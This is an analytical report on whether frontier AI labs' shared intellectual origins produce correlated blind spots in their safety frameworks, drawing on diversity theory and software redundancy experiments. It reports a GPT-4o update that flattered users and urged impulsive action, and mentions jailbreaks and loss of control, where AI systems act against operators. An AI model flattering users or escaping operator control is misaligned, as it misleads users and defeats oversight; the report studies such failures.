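# Shared Intellectual Origins and Correlated Blind Spots in Frontier AI Labs' Safety Strategies

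## The question and the background it needs

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do if a model shows them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that none of its launch tests tracked this behaviour, known as sycophancy. Its safety framework, revised on 15 April, tracked only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

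A gap like this at one company may be an ordinary mistake. The larger worry is that several labs have the same gap because the people who decide what to test for learned the subject from the same books, forums, mentors, training programmes and donors. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the AI safety community's way of weighing catastrophic harms has shaped the frameworks that developers publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), drawing on earlier ethnographic work, warns of an "epistemic monoculture" in a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly warns of an "intellectual bubble", though Transformer itself gets most of its funding from one of the field's main donors.

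The charge contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim, about lineage, is that the labs have common sources of ideas, training, mentors, employers or funding. Biographies and financial records can show whether this is true, but how much the labs share also matters. Two executives who have read the same famous book share very little, but they share a good deal more if they also worked for the same employer and the same donor funded their early research.

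Another claim is that the common lineage narrows the labs' thinking, so that they take fewer threats and fewer safeguards seriously than they otherwise would. This is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe the same lab with a different history. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports a general form of the argument, that a homogeneous AI research community tends to neglect problems outside its members' experience, such as those AI creates in India. That argument is mostly about homogeneity of country, language, race and sex, while the claim about the labs is about viewpoint diversity, meaning differences in assumptions, methods and knowledge. A staff can be mixed by nationality but uniform in outlook, or the reverse.

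The remaining claim is that this narrowing makes the labs' failures coincide. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three labs has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking some threat. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all three overlook it is one in a thousand. If they always overlook the same threats, the chance rises to one in ten, and no lab catches what another missed. Failures are correlated whenever they occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

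The criticism holds only if all three of its parts are true. People with shared training may still come up with a long list of threats, and labs with short lists may overlook different ones.

### Three kinds of omission

When a threat is missing from a lab's framework, there are at least three possible reasons.

A blind spot is a risk that a lab has never considered. OpenAI allowed for this possibility in its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, which included a process for seeking out "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified.

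The lab may also have considered the threat and chosen a scope that excludes it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm that builds up slowly and that people can later repair does not meet the last criterion, even if it affects many people.

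The lab may also deal with the threat somewhere else. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI moved the risk of AI-driven persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), its limits on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. Similarly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. What a lab's documents cover can also change. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot readily be stopped. Neither is a tracked category in the 2025 framework, so anyone who read only that document would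 count two omissions that the company had since addressed.

The charge of blind spots applies only to threats a lab never considered, because a lab that weighed a threat and set it aside can take it up again when the evidence changes. Deliberate exclusions can still be unwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion unconvincing. Such exclusions may also reflect shared origins, since people with the same schooling may find the same criteria natural. But a dispute over criteria is about priorities, and the parties can argue it openly.

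The sycophancy case shows how hard these failures can be to classify. OpenAI described "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics", but its staff had discussed the risk for some time, the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, and some expert testers reported before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its other tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. People at OpenAI had thought of the threat but had no test for it that could stop a release. On the strict definition, this looks more like an unenforced policy than a blind spot, despite OpenAI's wording.

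### Rival explanations

Labs can also arrive at similar strategies for reasons that have nothing to do with who taught whom.

The labs may be looking at the same evidence. They build the same kind of system, and if such systems become good at biology, any careful company will start to worry about biological weapons. If so, companies whose staff come from quite different backgrounds should end up with much the same list of risks.

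The labs' frameworks may be similar because the labs obey the same laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives detailed guidance on what to assess. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with both. But influence also ran the other way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for regulation. A law modelled on the labs' ideas could pass their shared assumptions on to companies with no tie to them. Comparing dates helps somewhat, because anything the frameworks had in common before lawmakers began drafting cannot have come from the law.

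Imitation is another possible explanation. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and hoped that competitors would follow. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Companies copy rivals even without personal ties, but they may do so more readily when their safety teams know each other. In that case, imitation is one way a shared lineage makes strategies similar, and separating the two explanations requires knowing who copies whom.

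Commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Competition makes delay costly and gives companies a reason to please customers. In its current policy, Anthropic says that because of how other developers act, it cannot commit alone to everything it recommends for the industry. In the sycophancy case, OpenAI believed that adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. If commercial pressure explains the gaps, they should appear where safeguards are costly or annoy users, including for threats that staff know well.

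Finally, some problems remain unsolved at every lab. One example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, found that developers still could not fully prevent their systems from carrying out even well-known and plainly harmful actions. If nobody knows how to build a reliable safeguard, every lab's safeguard will have flaws, and a more varied staff would not have fixed them.

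### The labs, the communities around them and their critics

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. These labs are businesses that answer to investors or, in DeepMind's case, to Google. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their researchers could publish from around 2022, as they began to sell products. Any inference from the labs' public documents has to allow for the fact that legal and communications staff, as well as safety teams, have reviewed them. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have also published safety frameworks, which are useful comparisons where the companies' staff have different intellectual backgrounds.

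Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. It began with causes such as malaria nets and deworming programmes. Many of its members came to give great weight to future generations, a position known as longtermism. This led them to focus on existential risks, which are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. AI became their top concern among these risks early, when few other donors were interested, so the movement became a main source of money for AI safety research. Its best-known funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

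The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, an internet forum on reasoning and its errors where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. Its central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His essays and his long Harry Potter fan fiction drew many later researchers to AI risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety field to Yudkowsky and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the thought experiment of an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense. It treats *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical agenda, as the point at which such worries became engineering tasks, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. The rationalist and effective altruist communities overlap heavily but are distinct, and many safety researchers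 belong to neither.

The rival tradition, AI ethics, grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. It concentrates on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. The two traditions clashed in public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Critics replied that the letter favoured speculative dangers over harms already under way. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists "homogeneity and blind spots" among the ethics camp's complaints about the safety camp. The complaint is that a cloistered group, mostly well-educated white men from affluent and secular backgrounds, mistakes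 its own priorities for those of humanity. The same piece also records the safety camp's complaint that ethics researchers dismiss catastrophic risk without sound arguments.

Bristow and colleagues insist that these are stereotypes. Researchers on both sides back many of the same policies, and a good many fit neither camp. The ethics tradition is still valuable as a second list of threats to compare with the labs' own, because it makes omissions easier to spot. But the tradition has its own lineage, and the comparison will not reveal a threat that is missing from both lists. Some of its members trace the whole safety movement to eugenics, an argument that *Whose Safety?* takes up and that safety researchers reject as unfair. The charge about the labs' blind spots does not depend on that argument, because the movement's origins, whether disreputable or respectable, would not show whether anyone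 had overlooked a threat.

### How a safety framework works

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. All three start from threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. They then work back to the capability an AI model would need for the harm to become likely.

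The result is an "if-then" commitment, which says that if a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place and will delay release or development until it does. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives the example of a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "if", or tripwire, is that the model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such coaching, and must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should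 neither release the model nor keep it.

Testing whether a model has reached the tripwire is difficult because nobody can responsibly run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a model and a laboratory and see whether they built a weapon more often than a control group did. Researchers can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but most often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that the model has reached the tripwire, though a poor score suggests that it is far away. Given this uncertainty, a company may leave a margin and act when a model seems close to the tripwire. Anthropic did this with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests and longer laboratory work gave ambiguous results, so the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

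OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a similar exercise at the company in August 2026. After early tests of Astra, a model then in development, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the tighter controls.

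Not every commitment is so firm. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. But the if-then format still ties safeguards to a list of capabilities written in advance. If the people writing the list overlook a threat, the framework requires neither a test nor a safeguard for it.

### What each kind of evidence could show

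Career and grant records can establish the labs' shared intellectual origins, sometimes down to names, dates and sums, but they don't show what anyone came to believe. Surveys and other studies of researchers can measure whether people who share a background also share opinions. Even close agreement wouldn't show whether they agree because of their shared background or because they are right.

Formal theory can identify the conditions under which a varied group makes fewer shared mistakes than a uniform one. Experiments and official inquiries in other fields can show whether this happens among real people and how large the effect is, though findings about intelligence analysts or bank supervisors may not apply to AI researchers. The labs' safety frameworks are the most direct record of what the labs decided to cover, but they seldom include reasons for omissions. The *International AI Safety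 Report 2026* notes that outside checks on compliance remain limited, so the frameworks are better evidence of policy than of practice.

Analyses of technical safeguards can show that several labs depend on methods with the same failure mode, a condition under which a safeguard may not work, but they don't show why the labs chose those methods. Incidents are the only direct evidence that failures have occurred together. However, they are few, the public learns of them unevenly, and two labs may fail in the same month only because they face the same difficult problem. The most informative comparison would be with a lab that had different intellectual origins, faced the same evidence, laws, competitors and technical obstacles, and still prepared for other threats.

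## When viewpoint diversity reduces shared error: the theory

When several labs agree that a threat is minor, their agreement gives outsiders good evidence if each lab reached its view separately, but much weaker evidence if they all reasoned from the same assumptions. Basic statistics can quantify the difference.

### What another opinion adds

Suppose n judges each estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that an AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon. None of them tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors all have the same variance (average squared size), s². The correlation between any two judges' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two judges always make the same mistake.

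The error in the judges' average is the sum of their errors divided by n. The variance of that sum includes the variance of each error and the covariance of each error with every other. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which gives:

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As more judges join, the term (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same. If r is 0, a large enough panel can reach any desired accuracy. If r is 0.5, the panel's variance never falls below half that of a single judge, however large the panel.

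The same formula gives the number of independent judges, m, that would do as well as the n correlated ones. A panel of m independent judges has a variance of s²/m, and setting this equal to the expression above gives m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. METR counted twelve companies with safety frameworks. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, an illustrative figure, the twelve would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent judges (12/6.5). Three such companies would be equivalent to 1.5, so the other nine together would add about a third of a judge. At a correlation of 0.1, the twelve would be equivalent to 5.7.

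*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that for a decision-maker, consulting several dependent sources is equivalent to consulting a smaller number of independent ones. The value of each additional source can also fall very rapidly.

Judges may also lean in the same direction, which the formula above rules out. *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of lecture slides by Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, gives the expected squared error of a group's average as B² + Var/n + [(n − 1)/n]Cov, where B is the judges' average bias. (With no bias and a covariance of rs², this reduces to the earlier formula.) The B² term does not depend on n, so if the staff of every lab had learned to underrate some threat by the same amount, consulting more labs would not correct that error.

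This matters most to people who treat the companies' agreement as evidence. Twelve frameworks that leave out the same threat may provide less evidence than two independent opinions would, but a regulator may conclude that twelve expert teams have dismissed the threat.

### Disagreement in a group's forecast

The formulas so far describe what to expect over many questions. For a single question, Page uses an identity that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

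squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − diversity of their predictions

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the group's average. Suppose three labs forecast that a model will take 6, 12 and 15 months to master some dangerous task, and the right answer is 10. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, which average 15. The group's average forecast is 11, and the squared distances from it are 25, 1 and 16, which average 14. The group's squared error is therefore 15 − 14 = 1, which matches its average forecast being one month off.

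If all three labs had said 13, each would have had a squared error of 9, which is lower than the average for the three labs that disagreed. But with no diversity to subtract, the group's squared error would also have been 9.

Page's real example uses the statistician Francis Galton's records of a crowd guessing the weight of a steer. The average squared error of the individual guesses was 2,956.0 and the diversity of the guesses was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the crowd's average was only 0.6.

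Part of this result also holds for other measures of error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average answer beats an answer picked at random on any strictly convex measure (roughly, one that penalises large errors more than proportionately). *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), which is about combining machine-learning models, derives a similar breakdown into individual error and diversity for many measures, including some for classification tasks.

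Adding diversity does not necessarily reduce a group's error. If the lab that forecast 15 months had instead forecast 27, diversity would have risen from 14 to 78, but the members' average squared error would have risen more, from 15 to 103, so the group's squared error would have gone from 1 to 25. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes the general objection that diversity and average error depend on the same predictions, so changing one usually changes the other. In Romaniega's two-person example, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the group's squared error becomes more than forty times larger. Page, in a book that Romaniega quotes, also says that picking the three people who differ most is an even worse plan than picking the three most accurate.

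A group can only find the right balance if it can check its members' accuracy. In the Netflix Prize, another of Page's examples, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10%, and scored the entries against real ratings it had held back. One team, BellKor, built 107 models. The best one improved on Netflix's system by 6.8%, while a combination of models improved on it by 8.4%. Labs that forecast catastrophes have no such data to check against, so they can't easily tell a dissenter who has noticed something from one who is just wrong.

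### Why independent teams still fail together

People may make correlated errors because they had the same teachers, but people who have never met can make them too. Engineers working on critical software in the 1980s faced this problem when they hoped to make systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result for each output. If the versions failed independently, a majority would hardly ever fail at the same time.

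Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed why separate teams are not enough. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two randomly chosen programmers work without any contact, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

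P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independent failures would give only the squared average. The variance in difficulty is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) think this will probably never happen. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence experimentally.

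The same reasoning applies to labs and threats. Suppose every lab catches the easier half of all threats and has a 20% chance of missing each threat in the harder half. Each lab then misses 10% of threats overall. If the labs' misses were independent across all threats, two labs would both miss 1%, but they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the harder half, which is 2% of all threats. That is twice the rate independence implies, and the ratio grows with more labs. Four labs would all miss 0.08% of threats, eight times the 0.01% expected under independence.

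The labs in this example need not have any books, mentors or donors in common. If the labs missed the same threats, that alone is not evidence of shared lineage, because some threats may be hard for anyone to see. Critics would need to show that the labs miss the same threats more often than the difficulty of those threats can explain.

But θ(x) depends on the population of programmers as well as the input, since people with one kind of training may find easy what people with another find hard. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B. As Popov and Littlewood explain, the chance that both teams fail is then the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between θ for method A and θ for method B, which can be negative.

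Suppose half of all threats are biological and half are cyberattacks. One lab misses 20% of the biological threats and none of the cyberattacks, while another lab does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but they never miss the same threat, whereas if their failures were independent, both would miss the same 1% of threats. Popov and Littlewood doubt that real covariances will often be negative. Even so, in their model a pair of different methods can do no worse than the original single-method result.

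A lab with different intellectual origins could therefore help show whether other labs miss the same threats because of their shared origins or because those threats are hard to spot. It should miss the same threats only if they are hard for everyone.

The model also implies that adding experts to a majority vote helps only on questions that most experts would get right. If 60% of experts would get a question wrong, a panel of three independent experts voting by majority gets it wrong about 65% of the time, and larger panels do worse.

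Popov and Littlewood note that some kinds of testing make each version more reliable only by making the versions less diverse. One is back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the versions side by side and investigate wherever the outputs differ. If all the versions give the same wrong answer, the engineers miss the fault. Similarly, labs that compare their risk assessments may correct only the errors they don't share.

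### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page (2004) make the bolder claim that a varied group can outperform a group of the best individuals. They support it with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In the simulation, 2,000 points lie around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver searches for a high value using a list of three step lengths, each between 1 and 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher value.

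Groups of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten random solvers reached 94.53. When Hong and Page allowed steps of up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. A group stops only at a point where every member is stuck. Hong and Page argue that the best solvers did worse as a group because they tend to have similar lists and so get stuck in the same places.

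The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver always finds the best solution.
- At any solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Given these assumptions, Hong and Page proved that, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group outperforms the same number of top performers picked from a larger random pool.

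In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected by adding the condition that no two solutions have the same value. It is trivial because the random draws can pick the same solver many times. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. A random group of fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group wins because it includes every solver. An employer cannot use this result to decide whom to hire, because applicants cannot be duplicated.

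Thompson also reproduced the simulation's result but disputed what it meant. If diversity were the cause, the most diverse groups by Hong and Page's own measure should have done best, but they did worse than the median random group. Thompson concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, answered the objection about randomness. They deliberately built groups whose lists covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these groups did significantly better than random ones. Hong and Page's measure had not captured this kind of coverage well. Grim and colleagues also confirmed the basic result. Over 1,000 random landscapes, nine random solvers beat the nine best 97.6% of the time. They report that Page showed in a 2015 reply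 that the theorem's missing condition was easy to supply. Kuehn argued in 2017 that Thompson's other points did little to undermine how political theorists use the result.

Yet Grim and colleagues also found a serious weakness. Because the values around the circle are completely random, a solver that does best on one landscape has no advantage on the next. The "best" solvers are merely lucky, whereas real experts should do well on new problems in their field. To model expertise, Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscapes so that neighbouring points had similar values, which let skill carry over from one landscape to another. Beyond a modest degree of smoothing, the best performers beat the random groups, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting). When the range of possible step lengths was much wider, random groups did better again.

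Other work casts further doubt on the general claim. Romaniega proved a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", by changing the assumptions so that one member of the diverse group makes a single solution worse and the search ends if two members keep undoing each other's changes. Those assumptions also build in much of the conclusion, but the theorem shows how sensitive the original result is to its premises. *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022) argues that Hong and Page's version of problem solving is too simple for "ability" to mean much. The related paper *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but finds that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

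So the slogan "diversity trumps ability" cannot support a charge against the labs. The more modest idea that a new member helps most by making progress where everyone else is stuck does survive the criticism. The person who can do this may not be the top scorer on any general test. If everyone on a lab's safety team learned to look for threats in the same way, another person trained that way may add less than a somewhat weaker candidate with a different method. Looking for unfamiliar threats may resemble the rough landscapes more than the smooth ones, since skill at spotting one kind of danger need not carry over to another. But that is a judgement about the problem that no simulation can settle.

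Hong and Page's result concerns diversity in how people represent problems and try to solve them. They warned that groups with more diverse identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust, even when those identities bring different ways of thinking.

### Dividing the work and sharing the results

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that researchers who agree about everything may still do better to work on different things. For example, twenty scientists might have two approaches to a problem, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 30% chance. Each approach needs only five people to have its full chance. If all twenty work on the one they agree is more promising, they succeed 60% of the time. If five of them switch to the other, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one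 works is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 72%.

Kitcher argued that ambition can produce this division when the pure pursuit of truth would not. If all twenty scientists work on the favoured approach, each has a 3% chance of getting the credit. If five switch, each of them has a 6% chance, even though they are working on the idea they consider weaker.

Labs that share an outlook need not pursue the same research, because managers and funders can pay people to work on safeguards that most of the field considers second best. The risk of shared error is greatest when incentives also favour the same few methods, for instance when donors, employers and colleagues all reward work on them.

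How quickly researchers share results also matters. Philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) models a situation like that of doctors choosing between an established treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this. Each doctor uses whichever treatment looks better so far and learns from the results of the doctors they are connected to. If early results for the new treatment are poor by chance, everyone in a fully connected community sees them at once and abandons the treatment, so nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparsely connected community, the poor results spread slowly, and some doctors keep testing the treatment long enough to discover that it is better. Zollman found that denser networks reached agreement faster but were more often wrong.

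*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later showed that this effect appears only for a small range of the model's parameters. The problem must be hard, with few researchers, small samples and treatments that are almost equally good. On easier problems, well-connected communities are about as reliable as less connected ones and reach the answer sooner.

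Catastrophic AI risk looks more like the hard case, because there are few frontier labs and they have little direct evidence about disasters that have not happened. A lab that removes a threat from its list may also stop running the tests that could show the removal was a mistake, much as Zollman's doctors stop trying the new treatment. If all the labs follow a rival's example and drop the threat together, nobody is left to gather the evidence. But there is little reason to slow the spread of news about a clear danger, such as a model that has escaped its controls, because such news is not a subtle statistical signal.

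Simulations of more complicated problems point to a similar trade-off. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) models a research strategy as a series of yes-or-no decisions, where the value of one decision can depend on several others. When the simulated researchers copied their most successful neighbours more often, they made faster progress at first but settled sooner on strategies that no small change could improve, even though better ones existed. The paper also simulates an AI adviser that recommends the same practices to everyone. The adviser helped only when the problem split into nearly separate parts and the simulated researchers followed its advice in moderation.

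Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, found that groups whose members adopt a randomly chosen better solution can outperform groups whose members always adopt the best one they know of. If the result carries over to companies, labs that borrow improvements from several rivals may eventually do better than labs that all copy whichever framework currently looks strongest.

### When similar labs may be safer

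The arguments for diversity mostly assume that the danger is every lab failing at once, but for some threats one failure is enough. If one lab loses control of a sufficiently dangerous model, the other labs' control of their own models may do little to limit the harm.

If four labs each have a 10% chance of such a failure and their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one lab fails is 10%, and so is the chance that all four fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one lab fails rises to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), while the chance that all four fail drops to 0.01%. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but independence spreads them over more occasions.

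Real labs probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose, as in the earlier example about missed threats, that half of all situations are safe for everyone and that each lab has a 20% chance of failing in the other half:

| Four labs, each 10% likely to fail | Independent | Correlated through difficulty | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 34% | 30% | 10% |
| All four fail | 0.01% | 0.08% | 10% |

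The middle column weakens the case for similarity. A moderate correlation makes it eight times as likely that all the labs fail but reduces the chance of at least one failure by only about a seventh. Similarity provides most of its protection only if the labs' failures coincide almost completely.

Similarity has another advantage, which does not depend on correlation. If every lab builds the same kind of system, safety researchers can study one design instead of several, and a safeguard that works at one lab should work at the others. Copying the best safeguard could then make each lab less likely to fail. If it cut the risk at each of four labs from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one failure would drop from 34% to 19%, even if the failures remained independent. A lab that ends up with a worse safeguard because it wanted to be different increases the danger for everybody.

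Finding threats is different, because one lab's discovery can help all of them. Suppose each of four labs has a 50% chance of missing some threat. All four will miss it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴) if their misses are independent, and 50% of the time if their misses are perfectly correlated. But independence helps only if the lab that notices the threat publishes what it knows and the others act on it. If every lab keeps its discoveries to itself, and a disaster at any one of them would harm everyone, independence is a disadvantage, because the chance that at least one lab remains unprepared is about 94%, compared with 50% if the labs always notice or miss the threat together.

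Labs with varied viewpoints will also raise more false alarms. If each of four labs has an independent 10% chance of mistaking something harmless for a serious threat, the chance that at least one does so is 34%. This is usually tolerable when an alarm only leads to an investigation, but less so when a single lab's alarm would halt everyone's work.

Viewpoint diversity is therefore most useful for identifying threats, reviewing one another's conclusions and testing new kinds of safeguard, as long as the labs share their results and somebody can tell the good ideas from the bad. It also helps within a single lab that practises defence in depth, where harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. It can do harm when each lab must get a task right on its own and one lapse endangers everyone, as with guarding the weights of a dangerous model. For such tasks, the labs would do better to copy the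 most reliable method available and have people with different training look for its flaws.

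## Experiments and official inquiries on shared error in other fields

Researchers cannot determine from theory how often real people make the same mistakes, or how much their schooling contributes. Software engineering offers the clearest measurements, because a program's output is either right or wrong and a computer can check it a million times.

### Programs written apart

By the mid-1980s, some safety-critical systems ran two separately written programs side by side. On the Airbus A310, two such programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

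Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 graduate and final-year students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests. Each test produced 241 results, and a program failed if any of them differed from those of a trusted reference program.

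Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

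Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. If the programmers had made the same mistakes because they had the same teachers, the shared faults should have stayed within one university. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 tests, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. The most experienced real-time programmer in the study, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as other participants.

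Some of these mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, the situation Eckhardt and Lee's model describes.

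The experiment is therefore evidence that people can make the same mistakes without having the same teachers or colleagues. It is weaker evidence about lineage in a broader sense, because all the programmers had studied mathematics and computer science at American universities and worked from the same specification in the same language. They could also consult the same textbooks, which Knight and Leveson allowed because rival companies would do so too. The paper reports the failures shared between programs from the two universities but not those shared within each university, so it doesn't show whether classmates' programs failed together more often.

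The result started a long dispute. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students, who argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. He and a colleague reported that, of the 82 faults found before acceptance in a UCLA study of six programs, only one pair was identical.

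Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. The UCLA specification also dictated the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs again rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, and one of the critics was on its team. The critics fairly objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was unrealistic because students had written small programs, but the same was true of the UCLA study.

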